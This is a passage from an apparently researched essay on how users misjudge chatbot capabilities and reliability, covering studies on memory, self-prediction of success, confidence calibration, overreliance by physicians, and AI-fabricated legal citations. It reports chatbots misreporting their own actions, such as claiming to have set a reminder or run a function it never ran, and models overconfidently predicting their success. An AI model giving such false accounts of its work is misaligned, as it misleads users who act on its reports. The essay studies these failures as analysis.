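People can also expect too little of a chatbot. One reason is what psychologists call *functional fixedness*, the tendency to see only the usual use of an object. In the classic experiment, people who needed something to hold a candle had trouble seeing that a box of tacks would do, because they saw the box only as a container.

Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025), in *Trapped by Expectations*, looked for the same tendency in 450 online workers using ChatGPT. Participants first rated how well ChatGPT could fulfil 18 kinds of request, such as finding a known website, summarising information or giving step-by-step instructions. Each then used it for one of six tasks, such as ranking three diets or three home insulation materials, and had to send at least four messages.

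People who used search engines more often expected less of ChatGPT at summarising. Frequent users of voice assistants expected less of ChatGPT in tutorials and in judging a user's decisions. Frequent ChatGPT users expected more of it in two areas, including social and ethical questions. These differences are in the direction functional fixedness would predict, but they are tiny. All the reported correlations are between 0.09 and 0.13 in size, so earlier habits explain between 1% and 2% of the variation in expectations.

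Liu and colleagues also found that messages from frequent search engine users had a median length of 60 characters, compared with 23 for people who rarely or never used search engines. This difference is hard to interpret because the two groups may have differed in many other ways. The paper also contains two incompatible breakdowns of how often participants had used each tool. In one, about 58% used a search engine at least weekly, and in the other, 85% did.

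The bigger problem is that the researchers assigned the tasks, so the experiment couldn't observe people who never think of giving a task to a chatbot. Encouragingly, when a reply visibly fell short of expectations, participants tended to adapt by following it with a more detailed and varied request.

### Memory and agents

Newer features have caused the same kind of confusion. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students in their twenties, about ChatGPT's memory feature. The feature saves facts from a user's conversations and adds relevant ones to later chats.

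Participants' answers about memory fell into four groups. Some thought that memory lasted only for a single chat. Others thought that whatever they typed went into the model's training. A third group, often with more technical knowledge, thought that the system summarises a conversation and stores the important points separately, which is closer to the truth. Many said they didn't know. One participant, an AI researcher, had never used the memory feature.

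Users' beliefs about a chatbot's memory affect what they do. When the model got stuck on a bad instruction, some participants opened a new chat to give it a fresh start. This works if memory ends with the chat, but the instruction could return if it was saved in a note that carries over. People who believed that their words went into training worried that other users might see them. This belief is partly right. Lin explains that chatting doesn't change the model itself, but a company may keep the conversations and use them to train a later one. Whether it does so depends on the product and its settings, and users can't tell from the model's replies.

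A few people in the WildChat conversations expected the chatbot to remember earlier sessions, but it had no memory between them. The belief that a chatbot forgets everything between sessions would have been correct on that website but was wrong about ChatGPT a year or two later. Someone who had learned the limit correctly and never checked again would then have been mistaken.

People can misunderstand more about agents, which choose and use other software to complete a task. *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, a study described in *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), examined what 24 participants from a large technology company knew about one such chatbot. According to O'Brien and colleagues, its users commonly expected it to follow fixed rules or look things up in a database. They also thought its answers came from searches rather than from what the model had learned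 in training. Someone who thinks a chatbot uses a database will probably expect the same question to get the same answer every time, and may see little reason to check it.

People can also have a clear picture of what an agent does without knowing how reliable it is. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) is based on 21 interviews about how chatbots work with outside services. In an earlier version of the same study, *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), everyone who tried ChatGPT with such a service saw ChatGPT as a go-between. One participant drew it taking the user's details to the travel site Expedia and returning with information and a link. Such a drawing can help someone judge where their data goes, but not how often the chatbot returns the wrong price.

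### Does a better mental model improve oversight?

If false beliefs about a system lead people to rely on it badly, explaining how it works should help. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained that a language model continues the user's text and the software filters the results before showing them.

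Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a job. Whenever they pressed a key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue, and the researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. The researchers expected participants who understood the system better to catch more mistakes.

The opposite happened. The group with the longer video did better on questions about how the assistant worked, but its finished letters had more errors for their length, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, this group had also accepted more faulty suggestions per word of the letter. The two groups didn't clearly differ in how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions, and raters judged their letters about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

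Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. The evidence for this is weak. The better-informed group did rate the assistant as easier to use, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of ratings compared. In an earlier pilot with eight people, the result was the opposite, with faulty suggestions making up 11% of those accepted by the better-informed group and 22% of those accepted by the other.

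Participants' first language may also be part of the explanation. English was the first language of 67% of the group with the short video and only 42% of the group with the long one. The researchers found no sign that this explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but the main result includes every error in the finished letter, even those participants made themselves.

Other studies have found that better knowledge of a system helps its users. O'Brien and colleagues cite one in which players who judged an AI partner's abilities more accurately won more games, although good players may also be better at judging their partners. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood its logic were better at overriding it when it acted unsafely than drivers who knew only how to operate it.

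These results are compatible if knowledge about a system helps only when it lets people predict failures. A driver who knows what the system responds to can anticipate situations in which it will respond badly, but knowing that a language model produced five suggestions doesn't help a writer tell which two contain a mistake. The longer video explained how the assistant produced its suggestions, but not that 40% of them would be faulty. The experiment is therefore some evidence that explaining the mechanism does not improve oversight, but it did not test whether telling people the error rate would.

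### Features and error rates

Most of these studies are about features, and they show that people often don't know whether a chatbot can open a link, remember a conversation or speak without a prompt. This only partly supports the second premise, which is about reliability, because hardly any of the studies asked users how often a feature fails. The best evidence on users' beliefs about reliability comes from prediction experiments such as Dreyfuss and Raux's.

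O'Brien and colleagues propose listing a chatbot's features on the screen, outside the conversation, as a row of icons or a standard specification sheet. They argue that the list should also show which commonly expected features are missing, since people tend to assume a chatbot has more than it does. A chatbot uses some features, such as web search, only some of the time, so users also need to know whether it used them for the answer they are reading. For web search, a record of the pages it opened would show this.

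Someone has to test the product to find its error rates, and test it again whenever it changes. A label that only announces a feature could even make reliance less safe. Suppose again that a model misreads 0.5% of clean invoice scans and 20% of phone photos. A bookkeeper who has always used a scanner sees a new camera icon, correctly concludes that the chatbot accepts photos, and starts photographing invoices because it is quicker. The bookkeeper then gets 40 times as many wrong totals.

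## Whether a model can report its own limits

A user who can't see what a chatbot can do could ask it. Someone with a photographed invoice might ask whether it accepts images, whether it will get the total right and, once it has given a total, how sure it is. These questions are about a feature, a task and an answer, and the replies can be wrong for different reasons.

### Asking about features

A model learns from text that people wrote before the product around it existed. Unless the product describes its features in the text it sends to the model, the model can answer questions about them only from its training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the website behind the WildChat conversations sent the model only the conversation and a few technical settings, so the model had no information about what the website could do.

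Many of the chatbot's replies were false. When a user asked for a reminder to phone someone in two days, it said it had set one for 2 pm, although it had no calendar. In a game similar to chess, a user told it to call a random function to choose the rook's moves. It reported that the function had returned 3, and conceded only after several more questions that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples". When another user asked it to compare two files, it told the user to attach them, but when the user asked how, it said it couldn't receive files.

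Insisting could make the chatbot's account of its abilities less accurate. After it declined to decode a cipher, the user told it that it could, and it replied that it could "run a simulation of the code in my environment". It had no such environment. Other replies were accurate, and about 31% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal. But a user who gets both accurate and false replies can't tell which to believe.

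Models can also be wrong about themselves. *Conversations over Clicks* (2025) describes a chatbot that gave December 2022 as the end of its training data, a year too early. A developer can prevent many such errors by including the correct facts in the instructions that accompany every conversation. Even so, ChatGPT wrongly told blind users in 2025 that it could describe live video continuously.

### Predicting success

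A developer can't list a model's chance of success on every possible task. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, points out that a model can't work out its own accuracy without an outside source of right answers. A model also doesn't normally see how its answers to other users turned out. It can still judge from the request whether a task looks hard.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how well models predict their own success on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta first estimated their chance of solving each task, then attempted it separately. The researchers switched off reasoning mode in models that had one, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its reasoning before making its prediction.

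They compared the predictions with the results in two ways. *Overconfidence* is the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell the tasks a model will solve from those it won't. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

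Every model was overconfident, but most discriminated better than chance. More capable Claude models tended to do better on both measures, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

A model's confidence scores can discriminate well between its right and wrong answers and still lead a user into bad decisions. Suppose a bookkeeper uses a chatbot to add up figures. A right total saves her $1 and a wrong one costs her $1, so on average she gains by using the chatbot whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

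| Invoice | Predicted chance | Actual chance | Average result of using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 98% | 90% | +$0.80 |
| Scanned | 90% | 60% | +$0.20 |
| Photographed | 80% | 30% | −$0.40 |
| Handwritten | 70% | 10% | −$0.80 |

The predictions put the invoices in the right order, but every prediction is above 50%. A bookkeeper who believes them will use the chatbot for all four invoices, expecting to gain $2.76, and will lose 20 cents on average. Using it only for the typed and scanned invoices would gain $1. The bookkeeper could do this by requiring a prediction of at least 85%, but would need a record of past results to choose that threshold.

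A model that predicted 47.5% for every invoice would be right on average, and so not overconfident, but it would be useless for choosing between invoices, whatever threshold the bookkeeper set.

### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues also had the models make this kind of decision themselves. Each model received nine offers in a row to write a program, earning $1 if the program worked and losing $1 if it didn't. It could decline any offer, and it saw the results of those it had accepted. Half the tasks were ones all the models could solve, and half were ones they all failed. Accepting everything therefore earned nothing on average, while perfect choices would have earned 50 cents per offer. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences.

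GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. Its discrimination had not improved, but it had in effect set a higher threshold for accepting offers, as it should have. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets.

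Every model remained overconfident to some degree. Their average predicted chance of success stayed above 50%, even though they could not do half of the tasks. Their decisions were roughly rational given those predictions, so the poor results came mainly from the predictions.

The instructions told the models to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence, which makes GPT-4.1's lack of improvement more striking. The choice of tasks probably helped the models too. A task that every model fails is likely to look harder than one that exposes a single model's unexpected weakness, and users most need to hear about the unexpected weaknesses.

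### Predictions during longer work

In a third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, starting work on a task did not reliably help models judge their chances of success. Ten models attempted 499 software repair tasks, with up to 70 actions for each, and predicted their success again after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after their first action. The models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

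*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with newer models on 100 harder software tasks. A second copy of each model reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |
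| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |

With only 100 tasks, these discrimination scores are too imprecise to distinguish from chance. Requiring a higher estimate of success before relying on the model helps little when discrimination is this poor. Kaddour and colleagues could remove almost all of GPT's average error by recalibrating its estimates against the results, but the corrected estimates would be close to 35% for nearly every task.

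When a second copy of Opus 4.5 reviewed unfinished work, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% when the work was a quarter done to 17% when it was three quarters done. The Sonnet models in the earlier study had instead grown more confident. But Opus's estimates fell by similar amounts for work that succeeded and work that failed, so its growing doubt was no more useful for telling the two apart than the Sonnet models' confidence had been.

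When the researchers told the reviewing model to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success, the share of failed attempts that it rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. GPT lowered its estimates for good and bad work alike. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for bad work than for good, although the difference could be due to chance. Asking a chatbot what is wrong with its work therefore seems better than asking whether the work is right.

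Overconfidence also varies between models, which makes a single prediction hard to interpret. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with models small enough to run on a consumer device. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Across two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points and Qwen by 38 to 41. A user who has learned how much to discount one model's predictions will have to learn again after switching to another.

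### How sure the model is of an answer

A model has more information for judging its own limits after it has answered. It writes by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text. Researchers can use these probabilities as a measure of its internal confidence, but users normally see only the words.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this internal confidence reaches users. In their first experiment, 122 people read a model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table compares how well the internal confidence and the readers' estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

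| Model | Internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models thus contained a useful signal that was mostly missing from their explanations. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by about 29 points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

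In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long ones had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies. (Wording that matched the internal confidence narrowed the gap.)

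The size of the overestimate depends on the questions. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' internal confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and most participants knew little about the subjects. People would overestimate less if the model were nearly always right. The difference in discrimination is more worrying, because it means readers missed information that the model had. But these models are old, and the study should be repeated with current ones.

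### Why the words sound too sure

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two explanations. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after committing to an answer, so it may produce whatever text best fits that answer, whether or not the answer is right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) adds that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it.

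Scoring can also reward bluffing. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, blame tests and training methods that count answers only as right or wrong. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing averages 0.2 and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing averages −0.6, so the model scores higher by saying "I don't know."

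*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 54 to 46 on the score that includes the penalty. Gemini 4 Carbon must therefore have given fewer wrong answers, even though it also gave fewer correct ones.

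### The best case for asking

Some models can state their confidence quite well when someone asks for a number. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. They scored the replies by the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875.

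Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). One volunteer is too few for a firm comparison, but the models' stated confidence was clearly informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, and if it had stated 83% confidence every time, it would have had a worse score of 0.143.

Part of this success came easily, because a quarter of the questions were almost impossible for a model to answer. A user could have guessed, for example, that a chatbot wouldn't know the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of the newer ones. Asking a model for a number is therefore worthwhile only if it has done well on such a test.

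Even a model that is fairly good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones has to withhold many right answers if it avoids errors by declining to answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that published scores for this ability, called discrimination, mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. They simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and declines to answer when its confidence is low. With a discrimination score of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

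Yona and colleagues therefore want models to answer but to express their uncertainty honestly. "I'm not sure" would mean that the model might well give a different answer if asked again. This is more attainable than identifying which answers are true, because it depends only on the model's own behaviour. It would help with inconsistent errors, such as an invoice total that changes between attempts. But Yona and colleagues accept that a model can also be consistently wrong, as GPT-6.2 Astra usually was when it missed a question in *Humanity's First Exam*. In such cases, even an honest report would sound confident.

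## Relying on answers where the model fails

The fourth premise of the argument is that people act on what they believe about a model. If so, we would expect them to accept some wrong answers that they would reject if they knew where the model fails. It is easy to show that people accept wrong answers, but harder to show that they do so because the model's limits are hidden, since haste and deference can have the same result.

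### Physicians with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could use ordinary reference sources and suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians got suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

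| | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three unaltered ones, so they understate the effect of the bad advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the unaltered cases, it averaged about 62% on the altered ones by either measure, so the physicians probably still got most of those right. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the bad advice.

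The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the missing benefit of correct advice. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis anyway adds to the gap without having been misled. *The Decision to Verify* describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues that did include people without AI. Those who answered medical questions with an AI system consulted other sources less and got fewer answers right than those who worked without one.

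Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring, but limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with the notes of those who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which the researchers call compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the model's text. But if PreA mostly suggested what a physician would have written anyway, the notes would look similar even if physicians had adopted its suggestions. The comparison also doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

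### What people did with planted errors

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* studied how people work while a chatbot misleads them. The researchers instructed a GPT-4 chatbot to include plausible errors in its replies and to defend them if anyone objected. They recorded how 77 people recruited from two universities clicked, scrolled, typed and pasted during three tasks.

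One task was to rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, and the chatbot gave a wrong ranking. Another was to summarise a 700-word scientific article, and the chatbot's answer contained eleven planted errors. For example, the article explained that sneezing flushes out particulates, and the chatbot changed this to cells. The third was to plan a trip to Copenhagen, and the chatbot's answer contained twenty errors, such as false admission prices. A search engine was available next to the chatbot.

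| Task | Heavy overreliance | Light overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Summary | Rapid scrolling, then one long copy or paste | Small corrections at precise places in the text |
| Ranking | A return to the chatbot for each item | One reading of the reply, then ranking the items alone |
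| Summary and trip | No matching pattern | Careful reading of the task before using the chatbot |
| Ranking | A long pause, a follow-up question, then acceptance | No matching pattern |

Pasting and overreliance are linked partly because of how overreliance was measured. For the summary and trip tasks, the score was the share of all planted errors that remained in the finished text. Someone who wrote most of the text alone would therefore score low even without spotting any errors, while someone who pasted everything would include them all. The instructions also told participants to use the chatbot and gave them 15 minutes per task, so some of the pasting may have been a sensible response to the time limit.

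The last row of the table covers only nine people, who suspected that something was wrong and asked the chatbot about it, with questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant explained his disagreement to the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". He was questioning the same chatbot that had made the error, and the researchers had instructed it not to back down. An ordinary chatbot might have conceded the point, but it might also have abandoned a correct answer under the same pressure.

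### Invented cases in court

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent such decisions. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers whose brief contained cases that ChatGPT had made up. By 17 November 2026, courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most involved people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved lawyers.

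The figure comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out inventions that nobody noticed. It also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI.

The database had 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 in early May 2026. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem showed "no sign of abating" despite news stories, training sessions and pleas from judges. If the November total is close to 2,000, the count has grown more slowly since May, though the count also depends on how quickly Charlotin finds and adds decisions.

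One of these cases began when Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced in Georgia to life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor's brief cited some cases that did not exist and others that did not support its argument, according to the state Supreme Court's opinion in *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026). The prosecutor had also drafted an order for the judge to sign, Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports. The judge adopted much of it, including the invented citations, and denied Payne's request.

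Bloomberg Law's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that, on appeal, the prosecutor again cited cases that did not match her argument. On 5 May 2026, the Supreme Court suspended her from practising before it for six months. It also threw out the order in the murder case, which rested partly on nonexistent court decisions, and told the trial judge to issue a new one without them. The new order may well reach the same result.

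The prosecutor apologised for not verifying the citations. The judge's mistake was different, because he was relying on a prosecutor's draft and may not have known that a model had been used to write part of it. Knowing exactly where models fail would not have helped him unless he also suspected that someone had used one. The Supreme Court therefore advised trial judges to review proposed orders with possible AI use in mind.

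### Why people accept wrong answers

Suppose a bookkeeper pays a wrong total from a chatbot. According to the argument, the bookkeeper could not tell that the total was doubtful. Three other explanations are possible, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Users can't tell which answers are doubtful | They check in the wrong places, and are about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones |
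| Users know the risk, but checking costs too much | They accept fewer wrong answers when checking is cheap or mistakes are expensive |
| Users defer to fluent or authoritative text | Style and order of presentation affect acceptance even if the content stays the same |
| Users know the limits and trust the answer anyway | Knowing more about the limits makes no difference |

*Cost.* If p is the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of a check that would catch it, checking pays when

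p · L > c.

A user who skips the check because it takes too much effort must therefore have some estimate of p. If that estimate is wrong, the effort explanation and the argument's explanation are both true.

Invented citations are a good test because they are quick to check. Hicks describes a free website where anyone can check whether a cited case exists. Suppose this takes a lawyer one minute, worth $5, and the penalty for an invented case is $2,500, which is what some lawyers in Charlotin's database had to pay. Skipping the check makes sense only if the lawyer thinks the chance of being punished for that citation is below 0.2%. Some lawyers may believe that, because they expect the case to be real or their opponent not to notice, but others probably never made the comparison.

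*Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025) shows how such a lapse can happen at a firm that knew the danger. Butler Snow had repeatedly warned its lawyers about AI and had controls and policies in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025). In a response quoted in ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings*, the firm explained that one of its partners nevertheless used ChatGPT to find support for what he thought was a well-established legal position. His confidence in that position gave him little reason to doubt the citations, although they could be false even if he was right about the law.

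The judge removed three lawyers from the case instead of fining them. In a passage quoted by Legal AI Governance, she reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many cases to cite. The number of cases is weak evidence that lawyers ignore these penalties, because lawyers who were deterred and checked their citations don't appear in any count.

In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three of them. The chatbot was neutral for some people and warm for others, and everyone could consult any other source. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often. Checking was no harder with that version, so effort can't explain the difference, but deference to style can. Deference to style also fits the earlier finding that longer explanations raise readers' confidence without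 helping them spot errors.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when physicians saw a language model's explanation first.

People can defer to an AI system even when its answer contains no fluent text. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced readers. Since the suggestion was only a category, with no prose to persuade them, the radiologists must have been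 deferring to the supposed source or using the suggestion to settle cases they found uncertain. Experience helped, which suggests that people resist wrong advice better when they can judge the case for themselves.

*Trust despite knowledge.* 4TU.Ethics' *I know very well, but all the same…* (November 2026) argues that knowing how a chatbot works doesn't protect people from it, because the problem is often what they want. Its example is Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s yet asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. The essay is about emotional attachment, and its argument applies poorly to invoices and diagnoses. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, so knowledge does seem to help.

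Confidence also counts against the explanation that users recognise bad suggestions and follow them anyway. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* tested clinicians with a decision aid that was not a chatbot. They made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the aid was right and 40% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not vary with the aid's accuracy. Clinicians who knowingly followed a bad suggestion should have felt less sure of that diagnosis.

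*Not knowing which answer is wrong.* The Pakistani physicians had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output. Ignorance of the fact that models make mistakes therefore can't be the whole explanation for their results. But the course could not tell them which three of the six suggestions were wrong. (The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped.)

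*The Decision to Verify* found that whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some always checked because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never saw a need to. This is the most direct support for the fourth premise, since both groups acted on a general belief about the chatbot. It also fits the idea that users can't see which answers are doubtful. However, the researchers had chosen plausible wrong answers, which may have shown few signs of error, and a payment of £0.10 per question gave people little reason to look closely.

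None of these experiments compared all four explanations. Together they suggest that people usually don't know which answer is wrong, and that the effort of checking and deference to the model affect whether they try to find out. So hidden limits are a cause of overreliance, but seldom the only one. Making the limits visible would help the physicians and the bookkeeper more than the nine people who already had doubts but let the chatbot persuade them.

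### When errors become rare

Automation researchers have long worried that people stop paying attention to a machine that is usually right. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, gives the example of autopilots, which failed to eliminate plane crashes partly because crews became complacent. It also cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. In the mammogram experiment, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility before introducing errors.

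Even so, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, as were half of the chatbot's answers in *The Decision to Verify* and half of the suggestions offered to the second group in Pakistan. By contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra gets about 2% of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong. The experiments with people didn't vary the error rate, so they can't show what share of errors people would miss at 2%, but there are three reasons to expect it would be larger.

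Checking becomes harder to justify, as in Gans's equations, so even a careful user will reasonably check less. People who never calculate whether checking is worthwhile also check less after long runs of correct answers.

Suspicion also becomes less reliable as errors become rarer. Suppose a reviewer feels uneasy about 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, two thirds of the answers that make the reviewer uneasy are wrong. If it is wrong 1% of the time, only about one in thirteen is. The reviewer can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but will probably start ignoring the unease after a dozen false alarms.

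The errors that remain may also be harder to see. Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions courts had since set aside. All the cited cases were real. A free lookup exposes an invented case in seconds, but finding a misstated one takes a careful reading, and recognising a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client. If developers eliminate the obvious errors first, the remaining errors will, on average, take more work to find.

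Better models can still leave users safer overall, but a drop in checking can cancel the gain. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so 2 wrong answers in 100 get through. If a new model is wrong in only 3% of cases but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of its errors, 2.4 in 100 get through, slightly more than before. If the new model's error rate were below 2%, the user would be better off even with no checking. Relaxing is most dangerous for people who used to check well, because a reviewer who caught only 30% of the old model's errors was letting 7 in 100 through and gains from the new model even if they stop checking.

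## Unused capability and what it means for misuse

People who can't see what a model can do will also miss help it could have given them. Some never think to ask, while others ask but leave out something the model needed to know, or overlook the right part of its answer. The term "underreliance" fits the first group but not quite the second, who use the model but get less from it than they could.

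When users overlook something a model can do, they usually lose a benefit. With dangerous tasks, this may also offer some protection, because people who want to do harm can overlook a capability too.

### Patients who asked a chatbot

An Oxford-led trial measured how much of a model's medical knowledge reaches the public. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios in which they had fallen ill at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named every condition they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

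The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
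| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% with every model | Under 44.2% with every model |
| Control group | Significantly more often than people using a model | No significant difference from people using a model |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model, which implies that a little under half of the control group named one. People therefore did worse with the chatbots than with their usual sources, in addition to missing information the chatbots could have provided.

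Bean and colleagues traced where the information went missing by searching the conversations for relevant conditions.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
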